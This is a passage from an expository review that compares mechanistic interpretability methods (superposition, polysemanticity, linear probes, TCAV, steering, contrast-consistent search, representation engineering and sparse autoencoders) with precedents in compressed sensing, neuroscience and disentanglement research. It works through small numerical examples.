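The readout fails only when both features are active, because they cancel and the layer looks as if neither is. If *p* is 0.01, this happens on 1 in 10,000 inputs, or 1 in 100 inputs that contain a given feature.

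To see how much of a feature the readout recovers, compare its average squared error, *p*², with the feature's variance, *p*(1 − *p*). The share of variance explained is

*R*² = 1 − *p*² / [*p*(1 − *p*)] = 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*).

This is about 99% when *p* is 0.01 and 89% when *p* is 0.1.

A linear readout does much worse. Write *v* for the variance of each feature. Since the features are independent, *h* has variance 2*v*, and its covariance with *f*<sub>1</sub> is *v*. The best straight-line prediction of *f*<sub>1</sub> is *p* + *h*/2, and it explains a share of the variance equal to the squared correlation:

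*R*² = *v*² / (*v* × 2*v*) = 1/2.

The probability *p* has dropped out, so making the features rarer doesn't help. Half of the variation in *h* comes from *f*<sub>2</sub>, and a straight line can't filter it out. ReLU can when only *f*<sub>2</sub> is active, because *h* is then always negative. This advantage depends on sparsity. The two readouts tie at *p* = 1/3, and the straight line is better when features are more common.

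Superposition also reduces the error here. If the unit stored *f*<sub>1</sub> perfectly and a readout always guessed 0 for *f*<sub>2</sub>, the total squared error would be *p*. With both features stored, it is 2*p*². At *p* = 0.01, the error falls from 0.01 to 0.0002, a factor of fifty.

Shi and colleagues conclude from this example that a low score from a linear probe doesn't show that a feature is missing from a layer, because a non-linear readout might recover it almost perfectly.

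Elhage and colleagues found that training can produce this arrangement without anyone designing it. They trained small networks to compress 20 features of decreasing importance into five dimensions and then reconstruct them. A linear network always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A network with a ReLU at the end did the same when the features were usually active. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, beginning with the less important ones. At first it placed them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, as in *h* = *f*<sub>1</sub> − *f*<sub>2</sub>.

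### The debt to compressed sensing

Compressed sensing is a branch of mathematics that studies when one can recover a long vector with few non-zero entries from a small number of weighted sums of its entries. In the model *h* = *Wf*, each unit's activation is a weighted sum of the entries of *f*, so a network that stores features in superposition matches this set-up exactly.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues use colours to show why the vector has to be sparse. They place red, green and blue in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, so that equal amounts of the three cancel. A dark red (one third of full red, no green or blue) therefore lands on the same point as a salmon pink (full red, two thirds each of green and blue), and no readout can distinguish them. Ruling out colours that mix all three makes each point stand for only one colour, but salmon and white can then no longer be represented.

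The number of dimensions needed to represent the features depends on the readout. Shi and colleagues report that if at most *k* of *d* features are active at once, a readout that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations needs only a number of dimensions proportional to *k* log(*d*/*k*). For a single linear readout that works for every combination of active features, the number grows nearly as fast as the square of *k*. With 10,000 features and ten active at a time, the formulas give about 70 dimensions for the search and several hundred for the linear readout, ignoring constant factors. Claims about how many features a layer can hold often seem to conflict because they assume different readouts.

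The toy networks decode with only one linear step and one ReLU, so they are weaker than the algorithms of compressed sensing. Elhage and colleagues therefore use results from that field as upper limits on superposition. These limits are stricter than the one usually cited, which is that a high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many almost perpendicular directions. If every feature is active with a fixed probability *p*, adding features means more are active at once, and the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. At *p* = 0.01, the formula gives a limit of about 22 features per dimension, again leaving out a constant.

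So superposition in mechanistic interpretability is an acknowledged extension of compressed sensing. It stores information the same way, but its directions are learned and its readout is limited.

The extension is also useful to neuroscientists, who often compare two brains, or a brain and a network, by measuring how similar each system's responses are for every pair of stimuli and then correlating the two sets of similarities to get a score. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) derives this score for two systems that each encode the same *n* features in *m* units, but through unrelated random matrices. When *m* is much smaller than *n*, the score is roughly *m*/*n*. Two systems that each pack the same 1,000 features into 100 units would score about 0.1, and a neuroscientist might conclude that they had little in common.

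In simulations, pairs of systems that shared only some of their features could score higher than pairs that shared all of them but were more compressed. Liu and colleagues regard the score as a valid measure of similarity between patterns of activity, which can differ from similarity between features. Their formula assumes that the two systems' matrices are unrelated, which may well be false for networks with similar designs and training.

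### Polysemantic units without superposition

Polysemanticity is easier to observe than superposition, but on its own it is weak evidence of superposition. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the article that opened the *Circuits* thread, describes a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such units make circuits hard to read. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five, the weight between them has 25 possible interpretations.

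But a layer can be full of polysemantic units and still have a dimension for every feature. Start with two features and two units, and give each feature its own unit, so that the directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees, to about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The activations become

*h*<sub>1</sub> = 0.71*f*<sub>1</sub> − 0.71*f*<sub>2</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> = 0.71*f*<sub>1</sub> + 0.71*f*<sub>2</sub>.

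Both units now respond to both features. But the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other, and the linear readout 0.71*h*<sub>1</sub> + 0.71*h*<sub>2</sub> gives back *f*<sub>1</sub> exactly, however often they occur together. Shi and colleagues adopt a definition of superposition that excludes this case because it requires the feature directions themselves to overlap. Olah mentions rotation as a third, "trivial" way for a representation to be distributed.

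Superposition does imply polysemanticity. If a layer has more features than units and every feature affects at least one unit, some unit must respond to two or more features. This is why researchers came to superposition through polysemantic units, but they can't infer superposition from such units alone. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study in which the neurons of a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. Rotating the features relative to the neurons could produce a similar number without superposition.

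Counting polysemantic units makes little sense in some parts of a network. One can multiply all of a model's word vectors by an invertible matrix and undo the change in the next layer's weights. The model behaves exactly as before, but every unit in the word vectors now responds to something different. Individual units matter more in layers that apply a function such as ReLU to each one separately, because this singles out the units' axes. Elhage and colleagues say such layers have a privileged basis and usually reserve the word "neuron" for their units.

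*Zoom In* has better evidence for superposition than the cat-and-car unit. In one layer of InceptionV1, a unit detects cars from the pattern of windows above wheels. The next layer has no such unit and spreads the car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs. If the dog features lie along those units' own axes, the car direction overlaps with them, as superposition requires. Olah and colleagues suggest that spreading the feature this way frees neurons for more important tasks, and works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

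Neuroscientists also ask whether each unit has one meaning. A "grandmother cell" would be a neuron that responds to one's grandmother and to nothing else. According to Ivanitskiy and colleagues, the phrase began as a joke. Researchers found the best-known candidate, the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", in a human patient, but it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. That rules out a grandmother cell, but it doesn't clearly make the neuron polysemantic, since MI researchers require the properties to be unrelated and a neuron for the cast of *Friends* would have one meaning.

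*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) looked for such units in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Knauer and Rodner gave the model records from a hospital emergency department and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly each unit was associated with one category of diagnosis compared with all the others. The highest score was 0.73, and the best unit reached statistical significance on two of the four prediction tasks. They found no unit that responded almost exclusively to one category, so a unit can be informative about one concept while also responding to others.

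### Mixed selectivity is a different claim

The neuroscience term most often equated with polysemanticity is mixed selectivity, a neuron's response to combinations of task variables. Liu and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably. This is often harmless when describing a single unit, but the main results about mixed selectivity concern whole populations and suggest something other than superposition.

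In the central study, from 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. The monkeys had to remember two objects shown one after the other, and the experimenters tested their memory in one of two ways. Many neurons responded to combinations of test type and object identity. The team could still read each of these variables from the population after removing individual neurons' selectivity for it. The estimated dimension of the population's activity was high when the monkeys answered correctly and fell sharply when they made mistakes.

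A small example shows why high dimensionality is useful. Suppose two task variables, *a* and *b*, are each 0 or 1, and a later neuron should fire when exactly one of them is 1. If the available neurons respond to *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, no weighted sum of their responses with a threshold will do this. The third neuron has mixed selectivity, but the mixing is linear, so it adds nothing that the other two don't already provide. If the third neuron responds to the product *ab* instead, the responses to the four combinations of *a* and *b* span three dimensions rather than two, and the later neuron can compute *a* + *b* − 2*ab*, which is 1 when exactly one variable is 1 and 0 otherwise.

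Rigotti's group were interested in this non-linear mixing, which spreads a few variables over many dimensions so that later neurons can compute more things from them. Superposition instead represents many features in few dimensions, so later neurons receive interference along with the signal. The monkey recordings show the opposite effect, so they are not evidence of superposition in the brain.

Thorpe's local code shows an even clearer difference between mixed selectivity and polysemanticity. Its red-triangle neuron responds to a combination of colour and shape, so it has non-linear mixed selectivity. But it responds to only one kind of object, and Olah describes the code as monosemantic, the opposite of polysemantic. Whether a neuron is "mixed" depends on which variables the experimenter varied, while polysemanticity depends on what one counts as a feature. If each combination of test and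 objects counted as a separate feature, Rigotti's population would have many more features, and one could no longer rule out that some of them were in superposition.

Emin Orhan and Wei Ji Ma studied a problem that looks more like interference. In 2015 they analyzed theoretically what happens when an animal sees several stimuli at once and each neuron's response mixes its responses to the separate stimuli. They found that common forms of mixing can make the individual stimuli much harder to recover, usually harder than a large increase in noise would, and that the damage grows with the number of stimuli. The damage is smaller if different neurons mix the stimuli in different proportions. If every neuron took the same plain average, nothing in the population's responses would show which stimulus was which.

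This resembles superposition in that adding things together makes them hard to separate, but the cause is different. Orhan and Ma's populations have many noisy neurons and a few stimuli, so they have no shortage of dimensions. The toy model has no noise, and its errors arise because the features outnumber the units. The two theories are therefore only analogous, but the comparison suggests experiments, such as measuring how much noise a network can tolerate before features in superposition become unreadable.

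### Is it all "entanglement"?

In 2023 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued that other machine learning researchers had been studying polysemanticity and superposition for years under the name "entanglement". He thought MI researchers had overlooked this work, and that much of their own work on the two topics was less new than it appeared.

The literature he refers to took its goal from a 2012 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who wanted representations to "disentangle the factors of variation". In a model that generates pictures of faces from a short list of numbers, the representation is entangled if changing one number alters both the lighting and the angle of the head, and disentangled if a separate number controls each. According to Elhage and colleagues, researchers in this field have mostly trained generative models. At first they often specified the factors in advance,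 but from about 2016 they increasingly tried to avoid doing so.

The two small codes from earlier in this section are a good test of the equivalence Casper draws. The rotated code is polysemantic and entangled, since both units mix both features, and rotating it back disentangles it. So Casper is largely right about polysemanticity, and an entangled unit and a polysemantic one can be the same thing. But the rotated code has no superposition. The code *h* = *f*<sub>1</sub> − *f*<sub>2</sub> does, and no choice of axes can give each feature its own unit, because there is only one unit. Separating its features takes more numbers than the layer has, and the ReLU readout supplies them. Researchers who aim to give each factor its own axis are not trying to solve that problem, and they usually assume that only a few factors are important.

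Elhage and colleagues make a similar distinction, and suggest that superposition may be one reason disentanglement is so difficult. If many rare features matter collectively, there won't be enough axes for each to have its own. Casper anticipates a different defence, that the older literature was about autoencoders (networks trained to reproduce their input), not classifiers. He replies that one can build a classifier on top of an autoencoder, so the kind of network shouldn't matter. That seems correct, but it doesn't address the difference in the number of features.

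His complaint about citations is stronger. He finds no mention of entanglement in Olah and colleagues' *Feature Visualization*, the 2017 article that already discussed the cat-and-car unit, and only one in *Zoom In*. *Zoom In* says that resolving polysemantic neurons is "essentially the problem studied in the literature of disentangling representations", and adds that this literature tends to focus on known features in generative models. The sentence has no citation, and none of the article's 44 references is to work on disentanglement.

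Arora's work isn't among the 44 references either, although *Zoom In* uses the word "superposition" for a closely related idea. The group probably didn't arrive at that idea independently, because Gabriel Goh, one of the article's six authors, had extended Arora's approach to other kinds of vectors in 2016. Elhage and colleagues later acknowledged Goh's work, but they also described the study of polysemantic neurons as developing in parallel with Arora's research, so *Zoom In* may have combined a borrowed idea with a separate observation.

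Casper himself calls the 2022 paper's discussion of related work much more thorough. The paper states near the beginning that "feature superposition isn't a novel idea", and it discusses Arora, disentanglement, compressed sensing, sparse coding and theories of neural coding. After publication, its authors added connections that readers had pointed out.

Elhage and colleagues claimed more narrowly that, to their knowledge, nobody had unambiguously demonstrated superposition of features in a neural network before. They did so in toy networks, where they had created the features and could check how the network represented each one. They also mapped the levels of sparsity and importance at which superposition appears, and showed that a small network could compute the absolute values of features in superposition. Casper doesn't identify earlier work on entanglement that had done these things.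 Elhage and colleagues were largely unsure how far their results extend to large trained networks, whose true features nobody knows.

Casper also criticizes a 2022 paper in which some of the same researchers introduced an activation function that makes the neurons in a layer compete, so that fewer are polysemantic. Competition between neurons was already an established way to reduce entanglement, and the image classifier AlexNet had used a form of it in 2012. Casper thinks the researchers said too little about such precedents and made their technique look newer than it was.

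The charge of repetition therefore holds for polysemanticity and for the early citations, but not for the theory of superposition. This distinction determines which earlier warnings apply. When MI researchers look for the right axes for a set of features, they face the same problem as disentanglement researchers, and the same proof applies that unlabelled data can't settle the choice without further assumptions. When features outnumber units, the limits from compressed sensing also apply, and choosing better axes won't remove them.

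## Are probes, concept activation vectors and neural decoding the same method?

Linear probes in machine learning, concept activation vectors in XAI and multi-voxel pattern analysis in brain imaging all begin by fitting a linear classifier to a system's internal activity. The fields differ in what they do next. Some researchers report the classifier's accuracy, and others use its weights as a direction along which to measure or change the system's behaviour.

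### One fit, three names

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a system represents stripes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect some pictures with stripes and some without.
2. Show each picture to the system and record its activity as a vector *h*.
3. Choose weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w* · *h* + *b* is high for striped pictures and low for plain ones.
4. Measure how often the score gives the right answer on pictures left out of step 3.

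If *h* comes from a brain scanner, the method is called multi-voxel pattern analysis. A voxel is a small block of the scanned brain. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives its typical volume as 27 cubic millimetres, so each voxel averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. According to *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), neuroscientists designed the method to find out what information brain activity contains, after years of asking only where activity goes up or down.

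If *h* comes from a layer of an artificial network, the classifier is called a linear probe. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, use one definition for both cases. They trace the idea to neuroscience studies from 2003 onwards and name four groups who brought it to artificial networks in 2016, including Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio. Keller and Eisenmann call the two methods "essentially equivalent". The two terms therefore mean the same thing, but it is less clear whether the 2016 groups borrowed the idea or rediscovered it. Statisticians had already been using the classifier since the 1930s.

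Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced the concept activation vector (CAV) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). They train a linear classifier to separate examples of a concept from random examples. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups, which is the weight vector *w* of a probe. They credit Alain and Bengio with showing that simple linear classifiers can find meaningful directions.

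Neuroscientists and machine learning researchers also restrict the classifier for similar reasons. A flexible enough classifier could recognise dogs from the activity of the retina, even though the retina itself doesn't recognise dogs. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". Similarly, if each layer of a network depends only on the one before, later layers can't add information about the input, so a powerful enough classifier could decode from an early layer anything that can be decoded from a later one. A linear classifier tests more narrowly whether the information is in a form that the next stage could easily extract. Ivanova and colleagues point out that this is only a rough test, because real neurons and most network layers also combine their inputs non-linearly.

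### A worked example

Take a layer with two units and four training photographs:

| Photograph | *h*<sub>1</sub> | *h*<sub>2</sub> | *h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped shirt | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Striped awning | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Plain shirt | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Plain wall | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Neither unit can separate the two groups by itself. Unit 1 has the value 3 for both the striped shirt and the plain wall, and unit 2 takes the same two values in each group. But the difference between the two units' values separates the groups perfectly. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016), a tutorial for neuroscientists, uses a similar picture to explain why combining channels can reveal information that single channels don't.

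If striped photographs should score 1 and plain ones 0, least squares fits all four exactly with

score = 0.5*h*<sub>1</sub> − 0.5*h*<sub>2</sub>.

The probe classifies a photograph as striped if its score is above 0.5. A new photograph with activations (6, 3) scores 1.5 and counts as striped. Another with activations (5, 4.5) scores 0.25 and counts as plain, although unit 1 is as active as it was for the awning.

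The two weights are equally large, but unit 2 carries no information about stripes. The decoder gives it a large weight because both units share a fluctuation unrelated to stripes, perhaps the brightness of the picture, and subtracting unit 2 cancels it. So you can't infer a unit's importance from its decoder weight. *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025) warns neuroscientists of the same problem, and contrasts decoders with encoding models, whose weights do measure importance.

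An encoding model instead predicts each unit's activity from the label. Here unit 1 averages 2 for plain photographs and 4 for striped ones, while unit 2 averages 2 for both. The encoding direction is therefore (2, 0), which is also the difference between the two groups' average activations. The decoder's direction is (0.5, −0.5), or *v* = (0.71, −0.71) when scaled to length one. Either could reasonably be called "the stripes direction", but they are 45 degrees apart.

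### What TCAV adds to a probe

A probe measures whether a layer contains information about stripes. Kim and colleagues wanted to know whether stripes matter to a particular output, such as the label "zebra". Their method, Testing with CAVs (TCAV), combines a probe with the mathematics of saliency maps. Many saliency maps use the derivative of the output score with respect to each pixel. TCAV uses the derivative along the CAV instead. If *g*(*h*) is the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from the layer's activations, the sensitivity to stripes is

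*S*(*h*) = ∇*g*(*h*) · *v*,

which is the rate at which the zebra score changes as the activations move in the direction *v*. The TCAV score for zebras is the fraction of zebra photographs for which *S* is positive.

To continue the example, suppose the later layers compute

*g*(*h*) = 2 × ReLU(*h*<sub>1</sub> − 4) + *h*<sub>2</sub>,

and four zebra photographs have the activations (5, 3), (6, 4), (5, 2) and (3, 1). When unit 1 is above 4, the gradient is (2, 1) and the sensitivity is 2 × 0.71 − 0.71 = 0.71. For the photograph with (3, 1), the gradient is (0, 1) and the sensitivity is −0.71. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

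This score describes a whole class of pictures, whereas a saliency map describes a single picture. The score also ignores the size of each effect, so a concept that raises the zebra score by a tiny amount on every photograph gets the maximum of 1.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a CAV, so Kim and colleagues retrain each CAV, typically 500 times, against different random examples. They discard the concept unless its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In two well-known image classifiers, the method linked red to fire engines, stripes to zebras and Siberian huskies to dogsleds. However, passing the test doesn't guarantee that a CAV represents the concept it is named after. When they sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes. The vector may have captured the suits and ties in its example photographs.

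### From reading a direction to steering along it

Steering means adding a vector to a network's activations while it runs, so that *h* becomes *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength. The plain wall is at (3, 3) and has a zebra score of 3. Adding 1.41*v*, which is (1, −1), moves it to (4, 2). This raises the probe's score from 0 to 1 but lowers the zebra score to 2. Adding the encoding direction (2, 0) instead moves the wall to (5, 3), where the striped awning was. This also raises the probe's score to 1, but it raises the zebra score to 5.

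The probe gives the same reading after both changes, but the network's output moves in opposite directions. So a direction that is good for reading a concept may be poor for controlling it. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) also stress this difference in *Representation Engineering*.

Steering extends the earlier arithmetic of word vectors. With word2vec, NLP researchers found that taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gave a result close to "queen". Saphra and Wiegreffe see the influence of this arithmetic in today's steering vectors, many of which are also differences between two activations. The word-vector calculation ends with looking up the nearest word, whereas in steering the model's remaining layers compute with the altered vector, so researchers can see how it affects the model's behaviour. This answers an early criticism of word vectors, that some of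 their interesting properties had nothing to do with how models performed on later tasks.

The comparison with neuroscience is looser. Zou and colleagues write that adding or subtracting a vector can have effects "akin to stimulation or suppression". Neuroscientists have used electrical microstimulation for the same broad purpose, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the methods that established a causal role for face-selective neurons in seeing faces. But an electrode drives whichever cells are near its tip, while a steering vector changes every unit in a layer by a chosen amount, up or down. Both methods intervene on activity and observe the effect, but we can infer little about the side effects of one from those of the other.

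### Is contrast-consistent search a renamed probe?

An ordinary probe needs labels, which people can't provide if they want to know what a model represents as true on questions they can't answer themselves. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes–no question into two statements. For example, "Are cats mammals?" appears once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One of the two must be true, but the method doesn't need a label showing which.

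The researchers record the model's activations on both versions. They subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. They then train a linear probe to output a probability of truth for each version, *p*<sup>+</sup> and *p*<sup>−</sup>, by minimising

[*p*<sup>+</sup> − (1 − *p*<sup>−</sup>)]² + min(*p*<sup>+</sup>, *p*<sup>−</sup>)².

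The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalises undecided answers, where both probabilities are near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2% across five language models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In one model, a preamble full of absurd answers cut the accuracy of direct questioning from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not lower the accuracy of CCS. This result is hard to interpret because Burns and colleagues found that a preamble of correct answers had a similar effect.

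In 2023, Casper, who made the complaint about "entanglement", thought "contrastive probing" would be a better name for the method. He pointed out that the paper doesn't engage with the literature on probing, where others had already trained probes without labels. He also preferred to call the method "self-supervised" rather than "unsupervised", because it depends on pairs of opposed statements.

He is right about the citations. The paper calls its own product "a lightweight probe" and uses a supervised probe as its ceiling, but its related-work section covers prompting and truthfulness, and its references include no work on probing. His point about supervision is fair as terminology but easy to overstate, because a program can generate the pairs without knowing any answers. However, the training doesn't determine which of the two groups it finds is the true one. In their tests, Burns and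 colleagues chose whichever assignment was more accurate.

Casper's suggested name also leaves out part of the method. The existence of earlier unlabelled probes doesn't show that anyone had trained one to be consistent across negation, which is the paper's main idea. CCS is best described as an extension of probing, though the paper doesn't acknowledge the work it extends.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) shares a central weakness with other probing methods: the probe may detect a property that merely accompanies the intended one. Suppose every prompt includes somebody's opinion about the answer. Exactly one statement in each pair then agrees with that opinion, just as exactly one is true, so a probe for either property can reach a loss of zero, and the objective does not favour truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the general point that once CCS has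 removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) had already linked this work to the older probing literature by citing Alain and Bengio.

### Did representation engineering overlook five years of work?

Zou and colleagues proposed representation engineering as an alternative to studying neurons and circuits. They took inspiration from neuroscience, where some researchers explain cognition through connections between individual neurons and others through patterns of activity across populations of neurons. They wrote that the population view "currently has no analogue in machine learning".

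Yonatan Belinkov, who had reviewed the literature on probing, responded on social media. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he called the work important but said it did not address a large body of research from roughly the previous five years, including direct precedents and better baselines.

The sentence about machine learning is hard to defend. NLP researchers had been fitting probes to whole layers since 2016 to look for information in patterns across many units. Some had also intervened on those patterns. In a 2018 study cited by Ivanova and colleagues, Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used probes to find patterns related to grammatical agreement in a language model and then altered them.

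The method for reading representations, "linear artificial tomography", takes its name and its three steps from brain imaging: design a stimulus and a task, record the activity, and fit a linear model. To find a direction for truthfulness, for example, Zou's group asked a model how truthful statements were, recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, and took differences between pairs of them. They used the direction along which these differences varied most (the first principal component). Burns and colleagues had already tried nearly the same calculation on their own pairs, as a simpler variant of CCS, with 70.1% accuracy. Zou's group cite that paper for its findings about truth.

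They made larger changes to the methods for controlling a model. One method computes a new steering vector for each input by running the model under two opposed instructions and subtracting the activations. Another trains small additions to the weights so that the model doesn't need steering while it runs. They also applied the approach to many concepts, including emotion, bias and the pursuit of power. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, three Llama 2 chat models averaged 32.3% under standard scoring. Reading the truthfulness direction instead gave between 56.8% and 60.7%, depending on which examples the researchers used to find it. They fitted the direction without labels, but used labels to choose its layer and sign.

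The discussion of related work cites CAVs, Burns and colleagues, fact editing, and an earlier steering method called ActAdd, but only a revised version adds linear probes and work by Belinkov and by Yanai Elazar. Belinkov's complaint is therefore justified for the claim of novelty and the first list of references, but it doesn't count against the measurements or the new control methods.

### Information that a network contains but doesn't use

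Every method in this family can find information that has no effect on what the system does. In the two-unit example, suppose the later layers use only unit 2, so that *g*(*h*) = *h*<sub>2</sub>. The probe still classifies every photograph correctly, but stripes don't affect the output, because unit 2 behaves the same way with or without them.

The TCAV score can mislead here too. The derivative along *v* is −0.71 for every photograph, which gives a score of 0 and suggests that stripes always count against "zebra". The correct derivative, taken along the encoding direction, is zero. Retraining the CAV won't reveal the mistake if the shared fluctuation is present each time.

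Neuroscientists face the same problem. In 2018 Tijl Grootswagers and colleagues looked for brain activity from which a classifier could decode the category of the object a person was seeing, and compared that activity with how people categorised the objects. According to Hu and colleagues' summary, category could be decoded across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predicted behaviour. Someone who looked only at decoding accuracy would have concluded that far more of the brain was involved in the task. The link with behaviour is still only a correlation, so the study narrows down where the brain might use the information but does not prove that it does.

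To study language models, Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues built a synthetic dataset and inserted a property at random into half of the inputs, so that it couldn't help with the task. According to Ivanova and colleagues, probes could still decode the property. This is a stronger demonstration than the one in the brain, because the experimenters controlled whether the property was relevant. It also undermines the idea that training discards whatever a network doesn't need.

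In 2021, Elazar and colleagues tested directly whether a model uses the properties that probes detect. They identified a property with a probe, removed it from the activations and measured how much the model's behaviour changed. Probing accuracy did not reliably predict how important a property was to the model. Removing a property also does not show where the model uses it. If erasing part-of-speech information from an early layer damages performance, the processing that depends on it may still happen several layers later.

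Recent work mostly accepts the distinction between represented and used information. The 2024 framework for multilevel interpretability quotes the neuroscientists Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Pamela Douglas: "Decoding reveals the products, not the process of brain computation". Hu and colleagues make the distinction one of their principles for MI, and advise researchers to remove or change what they have decoded and check that later computations change as expected. Zou and colleagues had already sorted evidence similarly. In their scheme, decoding shows correlation, stimulating or suppressing a direction shows a causal effect, removing it tests whether it is necessary, and restoring it after removal tests whether it is sufficient.

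Researchers still sometimes infer that a model uses information because a probe can decode it. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2024 study in which a linear classifier applied to layer 12 of the small model Llama-3-8B distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. They conclude that the model determines whether a statement is true in its early to middle layers, and that later layers can still produce a wrong answer. The accuracy shows that information about truth is available in those layers, at least for unambiguous statements. Showing that the model relies on this information when answering would require removing it and finding that the answers got worse.

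## Are sparse autoencoders a rediscovery of sparse coding and concept extraction?

A probe can only detect a property that somebody has named and labelled in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns, without such labels, to rebuild each of another network's activation vectors as a combination of a few directions from a large set that it also learns. Researchers then look at what each direction responds to and name it.

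Neuroscientists call this kind of decomposition sparse coding, and signal-processing researchers call it dictionary learning. The dictionary is the learned set of directions, and a vector's code is the amount of each direction in it. The idea was 27 years old when SAEs became popular in MI in 2023, and XAI researchers had already spent several years using very similar methods to extract "concepts" from image classifiers.

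Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an acknowledged extension of sparse coding. Their relation to concept extraction is harder to classify, because the mathematics is nearly the same but one of the two papers that made SAEs popular doesn't cite any work on concept extraction.

### From photographs to transformers

In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field wanted to explain why many cells in the first stage of visual cortex respond to edges at a particular place and angle. They cut photographs of natural scenes into small patches, then searched for a set of patterns, called a dictionary, that could reproduce any patch by adding up a few of the patterns. The resulting patterns were small oriented edges, much like the ones those cells respond to. The next year they extended the model to dictionaries with more patterns than a patch has dimensions.

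Some of the mathematics behind sparse autoencoders (SAEs) predates them. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) traces the search for a sparse code under a fixed dictionary back to algorithms such as matching pursuit, from 1993. Signal-processing researchers later developed better ways to learn the dictionary, including K-SVD in 2006. In 2010 Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun trained a neural network to approximate the slowest step, finding the codes, which an SAE's encoder also does.

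NLP researchers then decomposed word vectors. In 2015 Manaal Faruqui and colleagues converted them into longer vectors of mostly zeros, which people found easier to interpret. Arora's group used K-SVD to find its discourse atoms, aiming to separate a word's meanings. In 2018 Anant Subramanian and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on word vectors, also for interpretability. These groups openly borrowed published methods and kept their established names.

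Olshausen, one of the founders of sparse coding, also helped apply it to transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. He and LeCun co-authored a 2021 paper, led by Zeyu Yun, that used dictionary learning on the activations of the language model BERT. According to credwood's newsletter post *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability*, the team found directions for the different senses of a word, for patterns within a sentence and for longer-range dependencies.

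The SAEs of 2023 had a different motive, which was to undo superposition. Elhage and colleagues had shown superposition in toy networks and suggested dictionary learning as one way to undo it. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried this with an SAE and published an interim report. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues built on that report in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), where they decomposed the activations of two small language models. They call the task equivalent to "the well-known problem of sparse dictionary learning", cite Olshausen and Field for it, and describe Yun's approach as similar to theirs.

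Soon afterwards, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) described its decomposition as "not new" and standard in dictionary learning. Anthropic's 2023 announcement of the paper also credited earlier work in neuroscience, machine learning and statistics.

### One objective, several constraints

XAI researchers reached the same mathematics by starting from CAVs, which need a set of example pictures for every concept. In 2019 Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues, including Been Kim, who had led the work on CAVs, published Automatic Concept Extraction (ACE) to avoid collecting these examples. ACE cuts the pictures of one class into segments of several sizes, runs the segments through the network and clusters the resulting activations. The centre of each cluster serves as a CAV.

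Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that ACE and its successors solve one problem. Suppose a layer has *p* units and researchers record it on *n* inputs, which gives an *n* × *p* table of activations *A*. They look for *k* directions, the columns of *V*, and a table of codes *U* that make

‖*A* − *UV*<sup>T</sup>‖²

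as small as possible. This is the sum of the squared errors over the whole table. On its own it doesn't determine the directions, because for any invertible matrix *R* one can replace *U* with *UR* and *V*<sup>T</sup> with *R*<sup>−1</sup>*V*<sup>T</sup> and get the same product. The methods differ in the constraint they add.

| Method | Constraint | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering | Each row of *U* has a single 1 and is otherwise zero | ACE |
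| Principal component analysis (PCA) | The columns of *V* have length one and are at right angles | A variant of ICE |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | *U* and *V* have no negative entries | ICE, CRAFT |
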